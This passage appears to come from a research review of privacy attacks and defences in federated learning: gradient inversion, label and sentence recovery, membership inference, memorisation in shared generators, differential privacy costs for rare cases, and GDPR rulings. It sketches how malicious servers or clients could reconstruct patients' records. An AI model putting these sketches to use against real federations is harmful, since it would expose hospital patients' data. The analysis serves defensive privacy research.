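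This method recovered 94–100% of the photographs in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from a single gradient of a two-layer network with 1,000 units. The server did not tamper with the model in that test. When the server could set the first layer's biases, the method recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred records on many datasets.

The method recovers unusual records first, because the units that respond to very few records mostly respond to atypical ones, such as exceptionally dark photographs. It recovers typical photographs late or never. In a hospital's batch, the first scan to leak would probably be the one least like the others, which also has the kind of variation that federated learning is meant to capture.

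*SPEAR++* (2025) recovers batches by using the fact that ReLU sets about half of the errors in a layer to zero. The attack searches for the way of unmixing the gradient that produces the most zeros. With 4,000 units per layer, it reconstructed every batch of 150 CIFAR-10 photographs but only 7% of batches of 210. With 1,000 units, it reconstructed every batch of 65 and 41% of batches of 100. Wider layers leak more because each unit adds another equation.

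A badly reconstructed row of ages and incomes can look like a real person, so errors are harder to spot in tables than in photographs. The attack in *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty, but only if the server alters the model. The server gives several first-layer units the same weights and different biases, which cuts the records into parallel slices. It compares neighbouring units to get the gradient of one slice, then uses an algebraic test to check whether the slice contains exactly one record. If it contains more, the server cuts it more finely in the next round.

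The attack recovers both the record and the value the model was trained to predict. It assumes that clients accept the altered weights without checking them and compute one gradient over all their data. The Swedish model also used tabular data, so this attack is closer to the regulator's concern than any experiment with photographs.

### Matching the gradient

Most image networks don't begin with a fully connected layer, so an attacker can't simply divide. In *gradient inversion* by matching, the attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this image would have produced, and keeps adjusting the image until its gradient resembles the client's:

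$$\hat x=\arg\min_x\;d\big(\nabla_\theta\ell(x,y),\;\nabla_\theta\ell(x^*,y)\big).$$

Here $x^*$ is the client's image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the model's weights and $d$ a measure of distance.

Reconstructed records can match the shared gradient exactly and still be wrong, because different inputs can produce the same gradient. For the linear unit above, the records $(0,4)$ and $(0,6)$ with errors of −0.2 and 0.6 also give totals of $(0,2.8)$ and 0.4. Adding units rules out some of these false solutions, but adding records to the batch creates new ones.

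Labels are much easier to recover than images, especially when clients hold different classes. The last layer's bias gradients are the logit gradients that make a client's model forget its missing classes. For the client with the 0s and 1s, they are −0.4 for each digit it holds and +0.1 for each it lacks. If the server's operator knows that the model gave every digit a probability of 0.1, they can subtract each gradient from 0.1 to find that half the batch were 0s and half were 1s. The same calculation would reveal a hospital's mix of diagnoses, even if no scan could be reconstructed.

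Valadi and colleagues tested whether images leak too. They gave the attacker the gradient of a single image after one training step and the correct label. Of five modern classifiers trained on ImageNet, only Swin-T, an image transformer, leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to its batch reduced the reconstruction almost to noise. Three object detectors leaked nothing when trained in their normal mode.

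To check that the attack had not just been too weak, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For the detectors, at least one random step improved the gradient match more than the correct step in 88–97% of comparisons, so the match gives an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance toward the true image. For two classifiers, the correct step was almost always the best one, but the attack still ended far from the true image, probably because many images fit the gradient about equally well.

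Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing images is improbable in modern, performance-optimised systems when the server follows the protocol. But small design changes, such as normalising the signals before each convolution instead of after it, made some networks vulnerable. Medical imaging often uses small networks at low resolution, which resemble the vulnerable ones, and the researchers say their conclusion doesn't cover these. The conclusion also excludes attackers who already have a model of what the client's images look like. They tested each setting on only one image, although they chose images that seemed especially vulnerable.

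### Sentences recovered by another client

Text leaks differently because the input layer of a language model is a table with one row per token. In models with separate input and output tables, only the input rows for tokens in the training text get a gradient, so an attacker can see which tokens the text contained. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, reconstructed sentences from such a set of tokens. Their attacker is another client, who never sees the other clients' individual updates.

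Every client has the shared model from before and after a round, so it can compute the average gradient $G$. With $c$ clients, an attacker whose own gradient is $G_a$ can compute the other clients' average gradient as $(cG-G_a)/(c-1)$. The attacker then builds sentences word by word, preferring continuations that match this gradient and read like ordinary language. Next, the attacker checks whether each sentence's gradient is present in the average at a consistent strength, takes the sentences that pass, subtracts their gradients, and searches again.

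In one test, four clients each had 32 short sentences from film reviews. The attack's first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and later passes brought the total to 100 with no false ones. The recovery rate fell to between 41% and 43% with 512 sentences and approached zero with much larger totals. Longer texts also caused errors, and at 96 tokens per sequence, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong.

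The full attack works on models such as Pythia and GPT-J, whose blocks run the attention and feed-forward layers in parallel. A reduced version recovered text less reliably on models that run them one after the other. The attack also requires clients to retrain the whole model.

Results for attacks that try to recover text don't transfer well between settings. *SOMP* (2026) describes an attack by the server that improved most on earlier attacks when texts were long and batches were large. When Shrikanth and colleagues ran it on their own models and data, it recovered no sentence exactly.

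The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Study | Attacker | Model | What the attacker sees | Best relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Server that follows the protocol | Five modern image classifiers | Gradient of one photograph | Partial structure from one classifier |
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | Server that follows the protocol | Two fully connected layers, random weights | Gradient of up to 128 photographs | 94–100% recovered exactly |
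| *SPEAR++* | Server that follows the protocol | Fully connected layers of 4,000 units | Gradient of 150 photographs | Every batch recovered |
| Diana and colleagues | Server that alters the weights | Fully connected layers | Full-batch gradients over several rounds | Exact records with a test of correctness |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Another client | Small language model | Average gradient of 128 sentences | 78% recovered word for word |

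The seemingly contradictory results for photographs come from networks with different first layers. A fully connected layer receives every pixel directly, while the networks that Valadi and colleagues tested first mix neighbouring pixels and normalise them. Nearly all the attacks assume that a client sends the gradient of a single step. In typical federated averaging, a client takes hundreds of local steps, so its update sums gradients from many versions of the model and is harder to invert if the client has many records. But Shrikanth and colleagues found the same recovery rate across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates, so local training isn't a reliable defence.

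### Was this person in the data?

An attacker may learn private information without reconstructing any data. In *membership inference*, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether a model trained on it. If the training data came from a dementia clinic, finding that the record was used reveals a diagnosis. The attacker usually relies on the fact that models tend to have a lower loss on examples they have trained on.

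A weak membership test is of little use when most candidates are not members. If 10 of 1,000 people were in the training data, a test that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members would flag 402 people, of whom only six, or 1.5%, were members. But if the records are so unusual that a model rarely fits one without having trained on it, the test might still flag 60% of members but only 1% of non-members. About 38% of the people it flags would then be members. Patients with rare conditions are therefore likely to be the easiest to identify, because their records are unusual, which also makes those records valuable for training.

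### Memorisation in generative models

A generative model can reveal training records by reproducing them, even to someone with no access to gradients. Shi and colleagues tested this for FlexOlmo, in which data owners share expert modules trained on their own text. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten 256-token continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

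The extraction rate was 0.1% (about 10 documents) for a public model that had never trained on the mathematics data, 1.6% (about 160) for the mathematics expert alone and 0.7% (about 70) for the combined model. The public model's rate comes from text that anyone could predict from its opening, so it is the baseline for the other two. Shi and colleagues chose mathematics because it was their smallest closed dataset and its expert had trained on it three times, which should make it the easiest to extract. They consider the risk small, but advise owners of private data to train their experts with differential privacy.

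The combined model's lower rate offers less protection than it seems to. Anyone who has the combined model also has the mathematics expert's weights and could run that expert with only the public one, so 1.6% is probably the better estimate. The test also counted only nearly verbatim copies of long passages, so a model that repeated one patient's name and diagnosis would have passed. The attack may miss some memorised text too, since it extracted only 60% of the documents when Shi and colleagues tried it on a model they had deliberately overfitted.

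Patel, Zhang and Wang (2025) point out in *Personalized Federated Training of Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* that diffusion models also tend to memorise training images, and that keeping the raw data local does not prevent this.

### What each shared part exposes

In *FedCG* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2021), each client keeps the first layers of its classifier private and shares only the later ones. It also shares a small generator that imitates the features the private layers produce, rather than images. The server combines the clients' generators and shared layers, and the clients use the result to improve their private layers.

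Wu and colleagues ran a gradient-matching attack against this design. When clients shared the whole network, the typical pixel error of a reconstructed CIFAR-10 image was about 6% of the full pixel range. The error was 49% when they shared only the later layers and 36% when they also shared the generator. Both partial versions gave useless images; for comparison, a plain mid-grey picture is never off by more than 50%. Sharing the generator gave the attacker slightly more information, but it raised model accuracy from 44.7% to 47.5%, about the same as sharing everything (47.2%).

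This evidence is encouraging but limited. The networks were small, and the server had to start from random guesses at the private layers. The shared part begins with a fully connected layer, and *SPEAR++* shows that an attacker can recover the inputs of such a layer at any depth in the network if ReLU follows it. Here those inputs would be the private features, and Wu and colleagues didn't test how much these features reveal about the image.

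In *PS-FedGAN*, by Wijesinghe, Zhang and Ding, each client trains a generative adversarial network and sends only its discriminator, along with the random inputs and labels from each training step. The server starts with a copy of the client's generator, with the same secret initial weights, and applies the same updates, so it ends up with the same generator. This cuts traffic by at least half, but it hides nothing from the server. With one CIFAR-10 class per client, a classifier trained on the rebuilt generators' images and a few real ones reached 67.0% accuracy, the same as when clients sent their complete GANs.

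The privacy tests in *PS-FedGAN* therefore cover only outsiders who intercept the messages. In one test, the eavesdropper knew everything except the exact first-layer weights, which Wijesinghe and colleagues multiplied by numbers just below 1. A classifier did no better than guessing on the eavesdropper's images. But one of the numbers was $1-10^{-21}$, which ordinary 64-bit arithmetic stores as exactly 1. With that number, the eavesdropper should have ended up with the server's generator, so something other than the weights must have caused the failure. Wijesinghe and colleagues also name membership inference as a risk of sharing GANs but don't measure it. A discriminator seems well suited to such an attack, because it estimates how likely an image is to be one of the client's real ones.

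Adapters expose less than full weights because they have far fewer parameters. The gradient of a rank-8 adapter contains only a handful of mixtures of a layer's inputs, too few to separate hundreds of tokens by algebra. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) makes up for the missing information with a generative model trained on similar images, which restricts the search to plausible ones. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) let the server poison the pretrained model that clients download, so that the clients' adapter gradients contain their data in a form the server can decode, for both text and images. Adapters therefore seem to protect clients better against an honest server than against a malicious one.

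Synthetic samples are the most limited thing a client can share, because the recipient can't draw more of them. Suppose a generator reproduces one patient's scan in one of every 10,000 images. A client that sends 1,000 images has about a 10% chance of exposing the scan. If it sends the generator instead, anyone who draws 100,000 images will almost certainly see the scan.

| What leaves the client | Can the recipient generate similar data? | Known route to the actual records |
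|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the whole network | Not directly | Division or gradient matching |
| Later layers only | No | Features, if the first shared layer is fully connected |
| Adapter | Not usually | Matching with a model of similar data, or a poisoned model |
| Discriminator with random inputs | Yes, if the recipient has the matching generator | Memorised examples |
| Generator or decoder | Yes, without limit | Memorised examples |
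| Language-model expert | Yes, as text | Prompting with the start of a document |
| Synthetic samples | Only with a new model trained on them | Copies among the samples |

### When good coverage is itself a leak

A shared generator that covers every client's data lets each client produce samples resembling every other client's data. In the five-client digit example, a successful generator would let the client with the 0s and 1s draw 6s and 7s in the handwriting of another client's writers. Patel, Zhang and Wang object to this when the clients are competing organisations, even if the generator never copies a record. For instance, a drug company could sample molecules typical of a rival's research.

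Clients can leak information about their data without sharing a generator. Wu and colleagues describe a 2017 attack in which a malicious client trains its own generator, using the shared classifier as the discriminator, until the generator imitates another client's examples. This would be especially revealing when only one client has a class, because the generated examples could have only one source.

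The privacy risk to individual patients depends on how many of them contribute data to each mode the generator learns. If a hospital has 5,000 scans of a disease, a generator can learn what the disease looks like without reproducing anyone's scan. With only one scan, the generator can't separate features of the disease from features of the patient, so covering the disease means revealing something close to that patient's scan. A disease with five cases at each of forty hospitals is easier to model safely, because the model can learn what the 200 patients have in common.

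Patel, Zhang and Wang split image generation into two stages. Each client adds heavy noise to its images and sends only the noisy versions to the server, which trains a shared diffusion model on them. Each client also trains a private model to remove the remaining noise. To generate an image, a client starts with the shared model and finishes with its own.

The noise hides fine detail much better than large shapes. Suppose a client shrinks a pixel of +1 or −1 to ±0.32 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.95. The noisy pixel then has the right sign only 63% of the time. But if 100 neighbouring pixels have the same value, their noisy average has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time.

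In a test with handwritten digits, two clients each had 5,000 images of five digits and 50 images of the other five. Models trained on one client's data often drew the wrong digit when prompted for a rare one, such as a 7 instead of a 4. The two-stage method drew the rare digits better. But each client had some images of every digit. A hospital with no tumour scans would get the rough shape of a tumour from the shared model, and its private model would have to fill in the detail without having trained on any such scans.

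## What do privacy protections cost in rare cases?

Attacks on federated learning use either the updates that clients send or the finished model. Secure aggregation hides each client's updates from the server with almost no loss of accuracy, but the finished model reveals as much as before. Differential privacy (DP) limits what anyone can learn from the model, but it reduces accuracy, most of all for variation that only one client holds.

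### Adding up updates without seeing them

In secure aggregation, clients add random numbers, called *masks*, to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums the masked updates. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 2 and −4 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret number, say 7 for hospitals 1 and 2, −3 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 10 for hospitals 2 and 3. The first hospital in each pair adds the number to its update, and the second subtracts it.

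| Hospital | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +7 − 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | −7 + 10 | 5 |
| 3 | −4 | +3 − 10 | −11 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The server learns only that the updates add up to 3. In practice the numbers wrap around at a large value, like hours on a clock, so a single masked message carries no information about the update behind it. To get a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its number of records before masking.

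If hospital 3 loses its connection, the other two messages add up to 14 instead of 7, because the masks they share with hospital 3 no longer cancel. Working protocols therefore let the remaining clients reconstruct the missing masks, which is necessary in almost every round when the clients are phones.

Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the clients' updates can reveal a lot. In a federation of two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs only the clients' average gradient, so secure aggregation would not weaken it. If only one hospital treats a disease, anything the sum reveals about that disease must come from that hospital.

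### Clipping and noise

Formally, as Patel, Zhang and Wang state the definition of DP, a randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

$$P[A(D)\in O]\le e^{\epsilon}\,P[A(D')\in O]+\delta$$

for every set of outcomes $O$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one element. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stronger protection.

The standard way to train under this guarantee is *DP-SGD*. At each step, it computes the gradient $g_i$ of every record in a batch of $B$ separately, shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $C$, and adds random noise to the sum:

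$$\frac1B\left(\sum_{i}g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

With $C=1$, a gradient of $(3,4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. No record can then change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size.

Clipping and noise both hurt unusual records more than common ones. A model has larger errors on records that it hasn't learned, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. Suppose a batch has 99 common records with gradients of length 1 and one unusual record with a gradient of length 10. Clipping to $C=1$ reduces the unusual record's share of the total length from 9% to 1%. The noise has the same scale for every feature, so it barely affects a feature that 64 records in the batch share but can hide one that only a single record has.

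The noise also affects the model as a whole. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) shows that DP-SGD with a fixed learning rate can settle at a higher loss than ordinary training. The paper's bound on this gap is proportional to the learning rate and to the squares of the noise scale and the clipping threshold. A lower learning rate shrinks the gap but requires more steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee. The paper models DP-SGD as the true gradient plus noise, so its bound leaves out the harm that clipping does to unusual records.

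### Protecting a record or protecting a client

Under *record-level* DP, $D$ and $D'$ differ by one record, such as one patient's scan. Under *client-level* DP, they differ by all of one client's data, so the server or the client clips the client's whole update to length at most $C$, and the noise has to hide all of it.

Secure aggregation reduces the total noise needed for privacy. If 40 hospitals send their updates openly, each has to add enough noise to protect itself, and the noise in the sum is $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$ times as large as one hospital's. If the server can see only the sum, each hospital can add about a sixth as much noise, and the sum is still noisy enough to protect all of them.

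A simple ratio shows what the model can learn under each kind of protection. Suppose that everyone takes part in all $T$ steps and that $m$ protected units, either records or clients, push the model in the same direction as hard as clipping allows. Their pushes add up to $mTC$. The noise partly cancels from step to step and adds up to only $\sigma C\sqrt T$, so the push is

$$m\,\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma}$$

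times as large as the noise. The factor $\sqrt T/\sigma$ is the ratio for a single unit, and it determines the privacy guarantee. For $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ it is 0.27. The table gives the resulting ratios for three ways in which a disease could be spread over hospitals.

| Patients with the disease | Record-level DP | Client-level DP |
|---|---|---|
| One patient at one hospital | 0.27 | 0.27 |
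| 5,000 patients at one hospital | 1,340 | 0.27 |
| Five patients at each of 40 hospitals | 54 | 11 |

Under client-level differential privacy, a disease that only one hospital treats can't stand out from the noise, even if that hospital has thousands of scans. The shared model learns a disease much better when its cases are scattered over many hospitals. Separately trained experts can learn a disease concentrated at one hospital, but they do worse when the cases are scattered.

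These ratios are upper limits, because real gradients don't line up perfectly and a hospital's clipped update covers everything the hospital learned in that round, so only a fraction of it reflects a rare disease. With a dozen hospitals, even a feature that all of them share has a ratio of at most 3.2. Client-level DP therefore suits large populations of phones much better than small groups of institutions.

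Client-level differential privacy (DP) makes little sense for separately trained experts, because an expert that barely depended on its own client's data would be useless. Record-level DP is the realistic choice for a design like FlexOlmo's.

### How much of a unique mode can survive?

The definition of DP also gives a direct limit on coverage. Suppose that only one hospital has scans of some disease, and that a model trained without this hospital would still reproduce the disease with probability 0.01, by luck or by resemblance to other diseases. Let $O$ be the set of trained models that reproduce it. Under client-level DP with $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the probability when the hospital does take part is at most

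$$e^{1}\times0.01+0.00001\approx0.027.$$

Federated training with this guarantee therefore fails to reproduce the disease at least 97% of the time, regardless of the training method or the number of scans.

At $\epsilon=5$, the same calculation gives $148\times0.01$, which is more than 1 and so no limit at all. (Applying the definition to the opposite outcome, that the model does not reproduce the disease, gives a limit of 99.3%, which is hardly better.) But a lack of a limit in the definition doesn't mean that the model will learn the disease. If training clips every client's update and adds Gaussian noise in every round, the exact limit is

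$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.01)+\sqrt T/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table compares the two limits at $\delta=0.00001$.

| $\epsilon$ | Ratio for one client, $\sqrt T/\sigma$ | Limit from the definition | Limit with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.72 | 20% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 1.12 | none | 11% |
| 10 | 2.0 | none | 37% |

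So even at $\epsilon=10$, which most people would call weak protection, a mode that one client holds will usually be missing.

The limit depends on how likely the model would be to reproduce the disease without the client's data. If other hospitals' data or a public pretrained model already gave it a 30% chance, the limit at $\epsilon=1$ would be 82%. Public data can therefore restore much of the coverage that client-level DP removes, unless the disease is missing from the public data too.

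Record-level DP permits much more. For a group of $m$ records, $\epsilon$ becomes $m\epsilon$, so with five scans and $\epsilon=1$ the definition no longer gives a useful limit. With Gaussian noise, the limit is 16% for five scans and 99.9% for 20. A hospital with many similar patients can therefore still noticeably influence the model. That is acceptable if the purpose is to protect patients, but it may not be if the clients are competitors.

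### What ALIGN-FL lost

Gulati and colleagues measured the effect of privacy protections on the five-client digit split, using ALIGN-FL, in which clients share only their decoders. In one protected version, each client trained its whole autoencoder using DP-SGD, with record-level privacy of $\epsilon=10$ and $\delta=0.00001$. The other replaced DP-SGD's noise with a smoothness constraint on the decoder. The table gives accuracy and FID, measured as before, on digits and on a similar split of clothing images.

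| Version | Digits, accuracy | Digits, FID | Clothing, accuracy | Clothing, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.25% | 81.9 | 69.75% | 118.0 |
| DP-SGD | 51.75% | 174.0 | 52.5% | 262.8 |
| Smooth decoder | 63.25% | 98.5 | 63.0% | 142.6 |

DP-SGD lowered accuracy on digits by 22.5 points, even though $\epsilon=10$ is a loose guarantee, under which one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 22,000. The protected version was still 8 points more accurate than unprotected federated averaging, but its images were worse (an FID of 174.0 against 148.7). The accuracies cover all ten classes together, so they don't show whether accuracy fell more for some digits than for others.

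The unprotected model had reproduced the clothing pictures mixed into one client's digits. Given such a picture, both protected models returned a typical digit, with more noise in the DP-SGD version. Gulati and colleagues count this as a success because the clothing stands for sensitive outliers. If the outliers were scans of a rare disease that the model was supposed to cover, the same result would be a dangerous failure, because a diseased scan would come back looking ordinary.

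The DP guarantee doesn't require this loss. The client had roughly 600 clothing pictures, and a record-level guarantee at $\epsilon=10$ sets no meaningful limit on a group that large. The pictures disappeared because of how the protected models trained, and clipping may be part of the reason. Each client set its threshold at the median length of its own gradients, so DP-SGD shortened half of them, probably including those from the unusual pictures. (A strict guarantee would also require adding noise to the median, which depends on the private records, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.) The evidence for the effect on outliers is a set of example pictures, not a count.

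The smoothness constraint penalises the decoder whenever a small change in the code doesn't change the image by about the same amount. A smooth decoder can't easily reserve a tiny region of the code space for one unusual record. The constraint reduced accuracy half as much as DP-SGD did, but Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that a formal link to DP is still an open problem. They give a theorem for generated images, in which the privacy parameter is $2T|\mathcal D_s|\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $|\mathcal D_s|$ is the number of images, and $\kappa$ depends on how smooth the decoder is. With their ten rounds and 5,000 images, $\kappa$ would have to be $10^{-10}$ for the parameter to equal 1. The theorem also covers images sampled in a particular way, whereas ALIGN-FL's clients send the decoder itself.

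### Noising only part of the model

To limit the damage from noise, Gulati and colleagues tried adding it only where private information could escape. They applied DP-SGD to the decoder alone, since clients never share the encoder. This hurt image quality without fully protecting privacy. The decoder produced incoherent images for the sensitive data, and when the encoder and decoder ran together, the output still showed traces of the outliers. They attribute this to the close coupling between the encoder and decoder during training.

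Generative adversarial networks seem better suited to partial noise, because the generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, which can stay private. But *Federated Generative Privacy* (Triastcyn and Faltings, 2019) reports that it is extremely difficult to train such networks with enough noise for a meaningful guarantee. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters it is about $1{,}000\,\sigma C$, while no single record contributes more than $C$.

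One study replaced formal differential privacy with an estimate of privacy for an average user. Clients shared their generators but kept their discriminators local. When clients' data distributions differed and each client held 2,000 images on average, a classifier trained on the generated digits reached 96.9% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for one trained on pooled real images. With 500 images per client, the accuracies were 83.3% and 97.3%.

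The average privacy loss can be low even when one person's loss is high. Suppose the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities in the definition of differential privacy is 0.001 for 999 people and 5 for one person with an unusual disease. The average is about 0.006, which looks very safe, but an outcome can be about 148 times as likely with that one person's record as without it.

Ren and Zhang's method, NODE, adds noise to each gradient only at right angles to its true direction, so the noisy gradient always keeps the same angle to the true one and training still moves in a direction that lowers the loss. They report a better balance of accuracy and protection against gradient inversion than earlier defences, on ordinary photographs and chest X-rays. But NODE can't satisfy differential privacy. Someone who knows every other record in a batch can compute the gradient with and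 without a particular patient and check which of the two has the fixed angle to the gradient that the client sent. NODE may therefore stop an attacker from reconstructing a scan but still leave it easy to test whether a patient's record was in the batch.

In Patel, Zhang and Wang's two-stage method, clients add noise to the images they send. The guarantee is *local* DP, which has the demanding requirement that any two possible images give nearly the same distribution of noisy versions. In the earlier example, the client shrinks each of a digit image's 784 pixels from ±1 to ±0.32 and adds noise of 0.95. Two images that differ in every pixel are then 19 times as far apart as the noise is wide, so anyone could tell their noisy versions apart.

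To bring this ratio down to 2, which corresponds to $\epsilon=10$, the client would have to shrink the pixels to about ±0.036. The average of 100 neighbouring pixels would then have the right sign only 64% of the time, down from almost always. Strong local protection therefore removes both large shapes and fine detail. The server needs many similar images to recover either, and a rare disease has few.

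They also criticise an earlier diffusion method that applies DP-SGD only to the last stages of denoising. Its training uses the actual noise added to each image, and they argue that this breaks the privacy guarantee for the unprotected stages.

### When is a shared model personal data?

The privacy protection European hospitals need depends partly on whether a shared model counts as personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Swedish heart-failure project put this question to the country's privacy authority, IMY, in the autumn of 2022. The two providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, used no real patient data while testing the set-up.

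IMY's final report, *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023), found that each of the two healthcare providers appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, but that combining the models was a problem. With some effort, either provider could extract personal data about the other's patients from the joint model, so IMY considered the exchange a disclosure of patient data. Such data are generally secret in Sweden, and IMY didn't examine whether an exception applied. It added that its conclusion doesn't hold for every form of federated learning.

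Valadi and colleagues describe the risk in this case as gradient inversion, but IMY's report names two other attacks, membership inference and model inversion. Both need only the finished model and the attacker's own data. Evidence that gradient inversion fails on modern networks therefore doesn't address IMY's concern. Secure aggregation wouldn't address it either, especially with only two participants.

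The attacks may be weaker than the report suggests. The providers estimated that one of them would take specialist knowledge and a couple of weeks' work. The membership attack requires the two hospitals' patients to be fairly similar, so it should work less well when their data are disjoint. In the report's version of model inversion, the attacker changes an invented patient's values until the predicted risk is close to 100%, then concludes that such a patient was probably in the training data. But a useful model would also predict a high risk for a very ill patient who was not in the training data.

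IMY suggested limiting overtraining and using DP, but tested neither. A follow-up study, *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, tried DP and fully homomorphic encryption on textbook models and found the encryption promising. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted numbers, which protects the updates in transit and on the server. However, a hospital that can decrypt the finished model could still run both attacks.

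Valadi and colleagues attribute the end of the project to IMY's review. They say Swedish regulators have since come to treat federated learning more as a way to share data responsibly, provided someone has assessed the specific risks. Five of the seven authors work for a federated-learning company and another works for AI Sweden, which supported the pilot, so they have a stake in this account.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has set a general standard for judging whether AI models are anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and must be assessed case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must pose only an insignificant risk that someone could use reasonably likely means to extract personal data from it or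 obtain such data by querying it.

The risk has to be insignificant for *any* person in the training data, so rare cases can determine whether a model meets the standard. A model that protects 9,999 patients and reveals one doesn't meet it, and an average-case measure like Triastcyn and Faltings' can't show that a model does. The opinion lists the uniqueness of training records among the factors to consider and DP as a relevant safeguard. It also tells authorities to consider direct access to the model, which every hospital in a federation normally has. It allows less demanding tests when only a few people can use a model, so a closed group of hospitals may find it easier to meet the standard than a group that publishes its model.

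A hospital that joins later or adopts the finished model also has duties. If the model still contains personal data, authorities should check whether the hospital assessed how the model was made, including whether anyone trained it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, discussed federated learning in *TechDispatch #1/2025*, written with the Spanish data protection agency. The document isn't a formal policy position. The EDPS considers federated learning less risky than exchanging the data and thinks reconstructing the data will often be impossible, but it warns against assuming that updates or models are anonymous. The assessment of anonymity should cover the clients' local models as well as the final one, since local models reveal more about a single client's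 data.

Some of the EDPS advice could harm coverage of rare cases. It suggests looking for statistical anomalies in updates to catch clients that submit false data, and comparing clients' datasets to judge data quality, since similarity offers some assurance. A server that followed this advice would place the least trust in the client that holds the only 6s and 7s. Secure aggregation, which EDPS also recommends, would prevent the server from inspecting individual updates for anomalies.

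The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) are meant to replace guidance from 2014, and the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The draft takes a relative approach, in which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). If that approach extends to model updates, a server that sees only masked sums might hold anonymous data, while a hospital that could recognise another hospital's patient from the finished model would hold personal data.
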